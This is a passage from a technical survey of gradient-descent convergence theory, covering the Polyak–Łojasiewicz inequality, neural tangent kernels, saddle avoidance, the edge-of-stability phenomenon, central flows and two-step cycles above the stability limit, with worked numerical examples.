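If the runs can end at different solutions, it makes sense to track the loss instead of the distance between runs. Let f* be the lowest value of the loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, or PL inequality, requires that for some μ > 0,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for all x.

The inequality means that the gradient must be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. It goes back to 1963 papers by Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Every μ-strongly convex loss satisfies it with the same μ, but a loss can also satisfy it without being convex or having a unique minimum.

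Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a proof of convergence that takes two lines. With a step size of 1/L, the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). By the PL inequality, this is at least (μ/L)(f(x) − f*). Each step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap:

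f(x_k) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵏ (f(x₀) − f*).

For other step sizes, the same argument gives a factor of 1 − 2μη(1 − ηL/2), which is below 1 exactly when η is between 0 and 2/L.

The parameters converge too. On an L-smooth loss, the squared length of the gradient is at most 2L times the gap between the loss and its minimum, so if the gap shrinks geometrically, the steps do too. Their lengths therefore have a finite sum, which implies convergence, as in the proof of Banach's theorem. But runs from different starting points may converge to different minima.

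Karimi and colleagues give the example of the non-convex loss x² + 3sin²x, which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its curvature varies between −4 and 8, so L is 8 and each step is guaranteed to multiply the loss by at most 1 − 1/256. This guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the loss after 1,765 steps, but a run from x = 3 with a step size of 1/8 takes only eight. Near x = π/2, where the curvature is −4, each step multiplies the distance between neighbouring runs by 1.5, yet they all end at the minimum at 0.

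The inequality also holds for every least-squares problem with a linear model, including those with more parameters than examples. It does not hold globally for neural networks. The inequality implies that every point of zero gradient is a global minimum, but Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have points of zero gradient where the loss is not minimal.

Liu and colleagues therefore require the PL inequality only in a region, with f* set to 0. They show how to check it for the squared-error loss ½‖e‖², where e is the vector of prediction errors on the training examples. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the predictions, with one row per prediction and one column per parameter. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀe, and its squared length is eᵀKe, where K = JJᵀ is called the tangent kernel. This squared length is at least ‖e‖² times the smallest eigenvalue of K, so the inequality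 holds with μ equal to that eigenvalue.

For the model that predicts ab, K is the single number a² + b². The inequality holds outside any circle around the origin, with μ equal to the squared radius. It fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. In general, the parameter settings where K has a zero eigenvalue form a set with m − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space, so adding parameters makes such settings rarer. With fewer parameters than constraints, K always has a zero eigenvalue, so the inequality can't be proved this way.

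If the inequality holds in a ball around the starting point with radius proportional to 1/μ, Liu and colleagues prove that the ball contains a solution and that gradient descent converges to one. They also note that networks with billions of parameters often train on so much data that the number of constraints is comparable to the number of parameters, so an exact solution may not exist. They therefore propose a weaker condition, which holds only while the loss is above some threshold, and use it to prove approximate convergence.

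### Contraction of the errors in very wide networks

The tangent kernel also describes how a gradient step changes the predictions. The step moves the parameters by −ηJᵀe, so to first order it moves the predictions by −ηJJᵀe. If K stays constant and the first-order description is exact, the new errors are

e′ = (I − ηK)e.

This has the same form as the update for a quadratic loss, with K in place of the Hessian. The errors contract exactly when all eigenvalues of K are positive and η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Two runs from different starts then approach the same predictions, although their parameters may remain far apart. At a solution, this limit on η equals the one set by the sharpness, because the Hessian there has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K.

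The step-size limit can differ from one solution to another. For the model that predicts ab, it is 2/(a² + b²), which is 1 at the solution (1, 1) but only about 0.125 at (4, 0.25). So a constant kernel is a strong assumption for a small model.

It becomes more reasonable as the model becomes wider. Suppose the model has N pairs of parameters and predicts F, the sum of their products aᵢbᵢ divided by √N. With one training example, K is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ², and multiplying out a gradient step gives

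e′ = (1 − ηK)e + η²e²F/N

K′ = K − 4ηeF/N + η²e²K/N.

Every term that makes the update differ from the simple case is divided by N. For example, suppose that F = 0 and K = 2 at the start, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.5. One step raises K by 25% if N is 1 and by 0.0025% if N is 10,000. When there are many parameters, each moves very little, but together they change the prediction substantially.

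For neural networks, the corresponding matrix is the neural tangent kernel. Liu and colleagues report that when a network's last layer is linear, the kernel varies by an amount proportional to 1/√width in a ball around a random starting point. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start, it therefore stays positive throughout training in a wide enough network. When a nonlinear function is applied to the output, the kernel may not be nearly constant, but they show that the PL inequality still holds for well-behaved functions.

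This argument covers only networks that behave approximately like linear models during training. In networks of practical size, the kernel can change considerably. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness often rises as training proceeds, so a step size below the limit at the start may exceed it later.

### Contraction in another metric

For some non-convex losses, every pair of runs converges to each other under a suitable measure of distance. *Beyond Convexity* (Wensing and Slotine, 2018) studies this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move continuously with velocity −∇f(x). A small displacement δ at x has squared length δᵀM(x)δ, where M(x) is a matrix with positive eigenvalues that can vary with x. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

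The flow contracts at rate α if small displacements between neighbouring runs, measured with the metric M(x), shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt). Wensing and Slotine prove that if the flow contracts in a metric of this kind, it converges to a unique global minimum. Strong convexity is the special case in which M(x) is the identity matrix everywhere.

Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² + x₁²x₂². At (2, 2) this loss has a curvature of −6 along the diagonal from upper left to lower right, so two runs on either side of that point initially move apart in ordinary distance. But the flow contracts at rate 2 in the metric

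M(x) = [2 + x₁², −x₁x₂; −x₁x₂, 2 + x₂²],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. At (2, 2) this metric gives displacements along that diagonal five times the squared length of equally long displacements towards the origin. As the runs move inward, the extra weight declines, and this outweighs the growth in ordinary distance.

Over-parameterized models need a weaker condition than contraction, which still implies a single fixed point. One such condition is semi-contraction, under which the distance between any two runs never increases. Wensing and Slotine show that if at least one run of a semi-contracting flow stays bounded, every run converges to a global minimum and the global minima are connected. This result allows a continuous set of solutions, but it does not cover the model that predicts ab, because that model's solutions form two separate branches, one with both parameters positive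 and one with both negative. The model also has a saddle at the origin, and a run that starts there never moves.

If a loss has a saddle, semi-contraction cannot hold on the whole space. Wensing and Slotine suggest restricting the analysis to regions that exclude the runs leading to saddles, but this requires finding a suitable region as well as a metric. For a given flow, the conditions on the metric M are convex, so it can be searched for numerically in many cases, but this is far from a practical test for a large neural network. The theory also gives no step-size limit, because it assumes continuous time.

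### Random starts avoid strict saddles

Saddles make it hard to prove convergence from every starting point, but very few starting points lead to them. A strict saddle is a point of zero gradient where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, a definition that includes many local maxima. In the model that predicts ab, the origin is a strict saddle because the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from (1, −1) moves first to (0.8, −0.8) and then continues along the line b = −a to the origin. A run that starts slightly off this line eventually drifts away from it.

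Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that this holds in general. If the loss is L-smooth and twice continuously differentiable, η is below 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution that assigns no probability to sets of zero volume, such as a line in the plane, then gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle.

The proof starts near the saddle. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) notes that the Jacobian at a strict saddle always has an eigenvalue above 1. By the center-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems, a run can then stay near the saddle forever only if it lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and such a surface has zero volume.

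We must still rule out that many distant starts land exactly on this surface after some number of steps. When the step size η is below 1/L, the update cannot send two different points to the same place, because it changes the vector between them by at most ηL times its length. The update also has a smooth inverse, so the starts that land on the surface after k steps have zero volume, like the surface itself. The total volume of these starts over all k is therefore also zero.

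Schaeffer and McCalla later extended the result to step sizes η below 2/L, provided that the points where 1/η is an eigenvalue of the Hessian have measure zero and include no saddle. At such points, the derivative of the update is zero in some direction. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, construct a loss that shows why the condition matters. It equals ½(x₁² − x₂²) near the origin and ½(x₁² + x₂²) at distances above 2, with a smooth transition between. With a step size of exactly 1, gradient descent moves from any starting point in the outer region to the saddle at the origin in a single step.

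But they also prove that such step sizes are rare. For every twice continuously differentiable loss, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every positive step size, even if the loss is not L-smooth for any L. At any given point, only finitely many step sizes flatten a direction, because they are the roots of a polynomial in η. So for almost every step size, the set of points where flattening occurs has zero volume.

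The step size may also vary. Muşat and Boumal cover a modified line search, which chooses each step size by testing whether the loss falls enough. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) treats schedules fixed in advance whose step sizes shrink to zero. Shrinking steps make saddle avoidance difficult to guarantee because the factor by which each update pushes runs away from the saddle approaches 1, but the push still accumulates without bound if the step sizes have an infinite sum. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) proves a similar result for a method that updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time.

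None of these theorems guarantees that a run converges. With a large step size it may oscillate or diverge, and then it avoids converging to a saddle only because it doesn't converge at all. For step sizes below 1/L, Lee and colleagues prove convergence to a local minimum, though not necessarily a good one, if the run stays bounded, all saddles are strict, and the loss satisfies a further condition on its gradient that holds for all analytic functions.

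Gradient descent can converge to a saddle that is not strict from many starting points. For example, the loss x³ has zero gradient and zero curvature at 0, but it keeps falling for negative x. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent converges to 0 from every starting point between 0 and 3.3.

Even when gradient descent avoids a strict saddle in the limit, it can take a long time to move away from it. In the double well with η = 0.1, a run from 0.001 needs 69 steps to get past 0.577, and starting ten times closer to 0 adds about 24 more. The delay can be much longer with many parameters. Musat and Boumal cite a 2017 result by Simon Du and colleagues that gradient descent can need exponentially many steps from a set of starts with positive volume. Adding random noise of equal strength in all directions reduces this to polynomially many steps with high probability.

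## What happens in neural networks when the curvature reaches the limit?

When full-batch gradient descent trains a neural network, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η. It then stays close to that value while the loss keeps falling, though not at every step. The run does not diverge, because the oscillations that begin above the limit push the parameters towards regions where the loss curves less. Several recent models predict the average path of such runs quite accurately. It is much less clear why the sharpness rises, and proofs exist only for simple models.

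### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues established this pattern in experiments published in 2021, although others had seen parts of it before. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness along the way. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units each, used the smooth activation function tanh, and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

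They first chose a step size of 2/600, so small that the sharpness never reached the limit of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

They then trained the same network with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the parameters began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction, each time a little further, as they would on a quadratic loss. The loss kept falling at first because the jumps were still tiny, and it spiked only after about 215 steps. It then came back down, whereas on a quadratic the run would have diverged. The loss continued to fall over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

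The same thing happened at many step sizes, each with its own limit. In one run, Cohen and colleagues waited until the sharpness had settled near 200 and then, at step 6,000, cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. So the sharpness had stayed near 200 because of the step size, not because the network happened to reach a region with that sharpness.

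A very small step size would avoid the edge, but training would take much longer. With cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probabilities for the correct class, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough that the sharpness never reached the limit, and 1,000 with a larger one. For a VGG network, a deep convolutional model for images, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 under gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps. Any step size below 0.317 would satisfy the stability condition at the start, but satisfying it along that whole path would require a step size below 0.0009, about 350 times smaller.

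Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it tends to drop late in training, because this loss has little curvature once the network assigns high probability to the right answers.

These results don't contradict the theorems in the earlier sections, but they show that the theorems' main assumption, a step size below the limit, fails here. At the limit, a step multiplies a small displacement in the direction of greatest curvature by about −1, so the update isn't a contraction even locally.

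### Why the oscillations do not grow forever

A quadratic approximation has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot show the effect of moving to a flatter region. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) derives a feedback loop from the cubic term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the curvature changes. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version of the argument.

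Suppose the parameters jump back and forth around a point w̄, along the steepest direction u, with current displacement x. Let S be the sharpness at w̄. Compared with its value at w̄, the loss at w̄ + xu contains an extra term ½x²S, from the curvature in that direction. But S itself depends on where w̄ is, so this term has a gradient too. To third order in the loss,

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

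The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second drives the oscillation and changes sign with x, so it cancels over two successive steps. The third does not cancel, because it depends on x² and has the same sign on both sides. On average, gradient descent therefore follows the gradient of the loss plus ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, so it lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. This effect grows with the size of the oscillation.

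One can picture the loss as a valley that narrows in one direction. On the valley floor, the slope along the valley depends only on how the floor rises or falls. On the walls, the loss also decreases towards the wide end, because the walls are less steep there. A training run that bounces between the walls therefore drifts towards the wide end.

### The cycle in two variables

Let y = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness, and let x now stand for the size of the oscillation, without its sign. A gradient step multiplies the displacement along u by 1 − ηS, which equals −(1 + ηy). The size therefore changes according to

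x′ = (1 + ηy)x,

an equation that Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, credits to Damian and colleagues. The sharpness changes because the averaged step moves the parameters by −η(∇L + ½x²∇S). To first order,

y′ = y + η(α − ½βx²), with α = −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩ and β = ‖∇S‖².

Here α measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. If both stay roughly constant and α is positive, the system has an equilibrium at y = 0 and x² = 2α/β. At this equilibrium, the sharpness equals 2/η, and the oscillation is just large enough to cancel the increase in sharpness from ordinary descent. If α is negative, ordinary descent lowers the sharpness by itself, and training leaves the edge of stability.

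The loss L(x, s) = ½sx² − 0.02s is a small example. Its curvature in the x direction is s, and with a step size of 1 the limit is 2. One step of gradient descent gives

x′ = (1 − s)x and s′ = s + 0.02 − ½x².

The run is in equilibrium at x = 0.2 and s = 2, where x alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 and s does not change. The table shows a run that starts at the same curvature but with a much smaller x.

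| Step | Curvature s | Size of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 2.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 22 | 2.28 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 1.99 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 26 | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 28 | 1.33 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 1.37 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

For about 20 steps, the curvature is above the limit but x is too small to have much effect. Then x becomes large, the loss spikes, and the curvature falls by more than a third of its peak value within a few steps. Once the curvature is below the limit, the oscillation dies out and the curvature slowly rises again. The sharpness of real networks often has this sawtooth shape because the push that lowers it grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

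In this example the next swing is larger than the first. In continuous time, the two-variable system conserves ½y² + ¼βx² − α ln x, so the cycles neither grow nor shrink. Their long-run behavior depends on smaller terms that the system omits. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a similar loss with an added x³ term, and in his simulations the swings die down and the run settles at the edge of stability.

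Real runs are also more complicated because several eigenvalues can reach 2/η. In one run from Cohen and colleagues' central-flow paper, the first reaches the limit at about step 2,900 and the second at about step 3,600. From then on, the parameters oscillate in two directions that affect each other, often chaotically.

### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues therefore gave up following each oscillation and modeled only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the limit, this path obeys

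dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² stands for the average of x². Its value is not a free parameter. The sharpness neither rises above 2/η nor falls while α is positive, and only σ² = 2α/β achieves this, the same value as in the equilibrium above. With several eigenvalues at the limit, a matrix replaces σ², and one finds it by solving a convex optimization problem. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation is just gradient flow. They call the resulting path the central flow.

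Substituting σ² into the equation removes the part of ∇L that would raise the sharpness. The central flow therefore moves along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. In the small example, lowering the loss requires raising s, so progress stops at the boundary. If the loss also sloped down in a third direction that left s unchanged, training would continue in that direction. A network with billions of parameters usually has many such directions.

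In this picture, a larger step size η moves the parameters faster but also confines them to a smaller region. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the rises in the actual loss curve come from the oscillations. Because the curvature in the oscillating direction is 2/η, the oscillations raise the average loss above the loss on the central flow by about σ²/η. In the small example at equilibrium, σ² is 0.04 and the loss is 0, whereas at x = 0 it would be −0.04.

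The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting points on six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, using small image and sorting tasks. The two usually stayed close in parameter space, whereas gradient flow moved away from gradient descent after the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations in each direction. This last prediction is a strong test because σ² is not fitted to the measured oscillations.

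The central flow's predictions get worse at larger step sizes, after very large spikes, and when terms beyond the third order matter. They are usually better for squared error than for cross-entropy, and better for smooth activation functions than for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. The experiments were small because computing the flow takes a lot of computation, and they cover only full-batch training. The flow is also derived by assuming that the sharpness stays at the limit, so it describes where training goes under that condition but doesn't explain why the sharpness stays there.

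### Models from 2026 that keep the oscillation

Three papers from 2026 describe some of what the central flow leaves out. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod. The rod's center follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, and a second equation describes the rod's length and direction. On a quadratic loss, the rod shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η and grows when it is above.

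They also analyze the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, whose curvature is S at the center and decreases away from it. If S is above 2/η, the oscillation settles at w² = (S − 2/η)/Q. With η = 1, S = 2.1 and Q = 1, for example, gradient descent can alternate between 0.316 and −0.316 forever. An oscillation can therefore stop growing without a drift towards flatter regions. Here the curvature at the center stays at 2.1, and the oscillation stops growing because the loss is less curved further out, as in the earlier example of a parabola that continues as a straight line.

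Marion criticizes Rod Flow for failing to reproduce self-stabilization when a run first reaches the edge of stability. His own model, Edge Flow, has separate equations for the center, direction and size of the oscillation. The oscillation grows when the sharpness at the center is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. The equations don't force the sharpness to stay at the limit, but it does in his simulations. A simulation step takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent.

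In tests on four architectures, all trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, Edge Flow closely followed gradient descent. On a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. The two models differ mainly at the onset of the edge of stability, where the sharpness overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it. Edge Flow reproduces these oscillations, and the central flow omits them.

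Marion then used the model to study loss spikes. On a small network, dividing each step for the center into eight shorter ones removed the spike at the onset, although the sharpness still settled at the same limit. Starting with a larger oscillation also made the spike smaller, because the push towards flatter regions began sooner. Likewise, in the table's example, starting x at 0.1 instead of 0.01 lowers the peak loss from 0.52 to 0.10. He suggests that a little noise in the steepest direction could make large training runs more stable, but he has not tested this at scale.

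Berthier asks when the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a flat floor and εh adds a gentle slope along it. As ε goes to zero, three timescales separate. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness oscillates around the stability limit over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the parameters move along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. This slowest motion is the central flow. With ε = 0.0001, the three timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

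This derivation explains why averaging works, but it isn't a rigorous proof. It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier notes that this fails for some artificial losses. In his comparison, Rod Flow, Edge Flow and a similar 2026 model by Antonin Chodron de Courcel all produce swings in sharpness, but often with the wrong size or timing, so they are only slightly more accurate numerically than the central flow.

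### Does the fall in the loss force the curvature to 2/η?

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, objects that self-stabilization explains only what happens near the edge, and not why runs from arbitrary starting points get there. He proposes an argument that covers the whole run. Let dₖ be the k-th step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it, in the direction of the step. The change in the loss is then exactly

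L(wₖ₊₁) − L(wₖ) = −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ).

This is the calculation behind the descent lemma, with the actual curvature instead of an upper bound. The loss falls if rₖ is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Let E be the sum of all squared step lengths and ΔL the total fall in the loss. Adding up the steps shows that the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, is

2/η − 2ΔL/E.

A loss that cannot go below zero can fall only by a limited amount, so if E grows without bound, the last term vanishes and the average curvature must approach 2/η. For example, if the loss falls by 1 in total and η is 0.01, the average is within 1% of 2/η = 200 once the squared steps add up to 1. Each step has a point where the sharpness is at least rₖ, so the sharpness must come arbitrarily close to 2/η or exceed it.

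But E does not always grow without bound. In the first example in the opening section, the loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 2, and gradient descent starts at 10 with a step size of 0.5. The distance to the minimum starts at 8 and halves at every step, so the steps have lengths 4, 2, 1 and so on. Their squares add up to E = 21.3, and the loss falls by ½ × 8² = 32. The formula gives 4 − 3 = 1, which is the correct curvature and far below the limit of 4. The identity holds for every run, including this one, where nothing forces the curvature upwards.

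The average comes close to 2/η only if E is much larger than ηΔL, meaning that the parameters move a lot relative to how much the loss falls. This happens in runs at the edge because the parameters jump back and forth. The argument shows that a long run cannot keep making large steps at a curvature well below the limit, but it does not explain why a network that starts at low sharpness begins to oscillate. Litman acknowledges that his theorems do not predict how long a run stays near 2/η or how the loss decreases there.

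### How far the rise in sharpness is explained

The sharpness rises only if moving in the direction that lowers the loss also increases the sharpness, so α must be positive. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) states this condition, but the condition doesn't explain why the sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why sharpening occurs, and the central-flow paper still describes it as unexplained.

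We can see how this happens in small models. Suppose gradient descent with a small step size trains the earlier model, which predicts the product ab with target 1, starting at a = b = 0.1. Both parameters grow to 1, and the sharpness first falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and then rises to 2. At every solution of this model, the sharpness equals a² + b². The model needs larger parameters to reach its target, and these make its predictions more sensitive to changes in the parameters.

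*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) finds a similar relation in shallow networks whose input features vary equally in all directions. In these networks, the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is the sum of the squared norms of the two weight matrices, and this sum approximates the sharpness increasingly well as training proceeds. The paper attributes the early fall in sharpness to the weights shrinking as the outputs align with the labels, and the later rise to the weights growing. In its experiments on a deep network, the size of the weights and the trace of the tangent kernel also change together, but the formula covers only the shallow case.

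The curvature of the loss function can also raise the sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for a tiny classifier with specially chosen starting points and a step size η of at least 0.9, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. It rises because the classifier's outputs move closer to zero, where the classifier is undecided between the classes and the logistic loss curves most. By contrast, the sharpness drops late in training under cross-entropy, as the outputs move away from zero.

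Other work examines when real networks sharpen. In *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) report that sharpness rises further when networks are deeper or trained on more data. Width has a less consistent effect, so they do not list it as a key factor.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same networks with ten optimizers and a wide range of step sizes, using large batches of 4,096 images instead of the full dataset. After they rescaled the step sizes to make the optimizers comparable, the sharpness curves nearly coincided until they approached the limit. This suggests that the rise in sharpness depends mainly on the model and the data. They also found that the sharpness falls to the limit instead of rising if the step size is so large that the limit lies below the initial sharpness.

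Random batches can also cause sharpening. In a solvable model with uneven noise in the labels, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds a kind of sharpening that disappears with full-batch training, so it cannot explain the rise that Cohen and colleagues measured with full batches in 2021. For deep networks trained on full batches, no theory yet predicts from the architecture and the data how far the sharpness would rise if the step size did not stop it.

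## Can convergence be proved for step sizes above the limit?

Proofs of convergence above the stability limit exist for several kinds of loss. Just above the limit, the third and fourth derivatives of the loss at a minimum determine whether a run settles into a small cycle around it or moves away. If the model has a continuous set of solutions, such a cycle can push the parameters towards flatter solutions until the run converges. Logistic regression on separable data converges with any constant step size, because the curvature vanishes as the loss falls. For convex L-smooth losses in general, a schedule that mixes short steps with very long ones eventually outperforms every constant step size.

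### Cycles and escapes just above the limit

The losses log cosh x and ½x² + ¼x⁴ both have curvature 1 at their minimum, x = 0, so their stability limit is 2. The table shows gradient descent on each with a step size of 2.2. It lists only even steps because the sign of x flips at every step.

| Step | log cosh x | ½x² + ¼x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
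| 6 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.43 | about 9,100 |

On log cosh x with η = 2.2, the run ends up alternating between 0.553 and −0.553. A step takes x to −x when ηf′(x) = 2x, which is 2.2 tanh x = 2x here. Near this cycle, every two steps multiply a small deviation by about 0.41, so the two-step update is a contraction there, although a single step moves points near the minimum farther apart.

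The two losses behave differently because the curvature of log cosh x decreases with distance from its minimum, while that of the other loss increases. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, proved that almost every starting point leads to the cycle if the loss is symmetric and its curvature falls steadily to zero on both sides of the minimum. In their proof, each step brings the run closer to one of the two points of the cycle. They also plotted the losses of three image networks along the gradient direction and found that these losses grow more slowly than a parabola.

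For losses that are not symmetric, we have to look at two steps at once. Put the minimum at 0 and write a, b and c for the second, third and fourth derivatives there, so that f′(x) ≈ ax + ½bx² + ⅙cx³. With a step size exactly at the limit, η = 2/a, one step gives

T(x) ≈ −x − (b/a)x² − (c/(3a))x³.

When T is applied again, the x² terms cancel:

T(T(x)) ≈ x − (2/(3a²)) · (3b² − ac) · x³.

If 3b² − ac is positive, two steps at the limit bring x slightly closer to the minimum. If it is negative, they push x away. Slightly above the limit, at η = (2 + δ)/a, two steps also multiply x by about 1 + 2δ. This outward push is proportional to x and the inward pull to x³, so they balance at

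x² ≈ 3a²δ/(3b² − ac).

For log cosh x, the derivatives are a = 1, b = 0 and c = −2, so the criterion equals 2. With δ = 0.2, the formula gives a cycle at ±0.548, close to the true value. For ½x² + ¼x⁴, c is 6 and the criterion is −6, so the iterates keep moving away from the minimum.

A third derivative of either sign helps. If the loss curves less on one side, the center of the oscillation shifts by −bx²/(2a) towards that side, where the average curvature is lower. In *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, Chen and Bruna (2022) discovered the criterion, which is 3(f‴)² − f⁗f″ > 0 at the minimum. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) named the property and proved that nearby runs converge to the cycle.

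Simple cycles can become unstable at step sizes further above the limit. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) uses the loss ½x² − ¼x⁴, a special case of the loss that Regis and Chewi analyze with Rod Flow. Between η = 2 and η = 3, runs that start between −1 and 1 settle into a two-step cycle. As η increases past 3, the cycles become more complicated and then give way to chaos, and above 4 the runs diverge. While a run is in a stable cycle, lowering the step size below 2 lets it converge to the minimum.

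### The criterion with many parameters

With more than one parameter, it might seem enough to check the criterion along the steepest direction, and Chen and Bruna had suggested that it must at least hold there. Mulayoff and Stich show that this is wrong. They assume that the Hessian at the minimum has only positive eigenvalues and a unique largest one. A stable two-step cycle then exists just above the limit exactly when

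3 Σᵢ bᵢ²/λᵢ > c.

Here λᵢ is the curvature in the i-th eigenvector direction, c is the fourth derivative along the steepest direction, and bᵢ measures how fast the curvature in the steepest direction changes along direction i. The earlier suggestion kept only the term in which i is the steepest direction. Since no term in the sum is negative, its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Their example is the loss ½x₁² + 0.1x₂² + βx₁²x₂ + 0.1x₁⁴. Along the steep direction x₁, the loss grows faster than a parabola, so the one-dimensional criterion fails for every β. An oscillation of size x in this direction pushes x₂ to about −5βx², which lowers the effective curvature along x₁ by 10β²x², while the fourth-power term raises it by 0.4x². The reduction is larger when |β| is above 0.2, which is the theorem's boundary. In their simulations, runs with larger |β| settle into a cycle and runs with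 smaller |β| diverge.

### How cycling can turn into convergence

A run in a cycle never reaches the minimum. Gan shows that a run can reach it if the model's single parameter z is replaced by a product xy, which makes the loss l(xy). If z* minimizes l, every pair with xy = z* is a solution. These solutions differ in sharpness, which equals l″(z*) times s, where s = x² + y².

One step of gradient descent moves the product approximately as z′ ≈ z − ηs·l′(z). The product therefore follows gradient descent on l with an effective step size of ηs. When ηs is slightly above 2/l″(z*), z goes into a cycle around z*, as in the one-dimensional case. Meanwhile, the parameters satisfy an exact identity:

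x′² − y′² = (1 − η²l′(xy)²)(x² − y²).

While z cycles, l′ is not zero and the gap between x² and y² shrinks. In Gan's setting, one parameter starts much larger than the other, so s is almost equal to this gap and shrinks with it. The cycle gets smaller as the effective step size ηs falls, and the oscillation dies out soon after ηs drops below the limit.

Gan's theorem makes this precise. Suppose l has a minimum at z* with positive curvature and 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0. If η is small enough and the run starts near a solution whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, gradient descent on l(xy) converges. Provided that the initial sharpness is not too close to the limit, the final sharpness is

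2/η − 3l″(z*)⁴η/(3l‴(z*)² − l⁗(z*)l″(z*)),

up to smaller terms. For l = log cosh and η = 0.1, the limit is 20 and the formula gives 19.85. If the sharpness starts at 22, then once the cycle has formed, the excess over the limit shrinks by roughly 3% per step.

The condition holds for binary cross-entropy, including with soft targets such as "70% class A", which give the loss a finite minimum. The quantity tested by the condition is exactly zero for plain squared error, but (zⁿ − a)², which corresponds to a deeper model, satisfies the condition for all n ≥ 2 and a > 0.

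The result applies only near a solution, so it doesn't explain how training reaches the edge of stability. Gan also trained a small tanh network on images from two classes of CIFAR-10 and computed a version of Mulayoff and Stich's criterion during training. The criterion was strongly positive while the sharpness stayed near 2/η. This fits the theory, but the theorem doesn't cover such a network.

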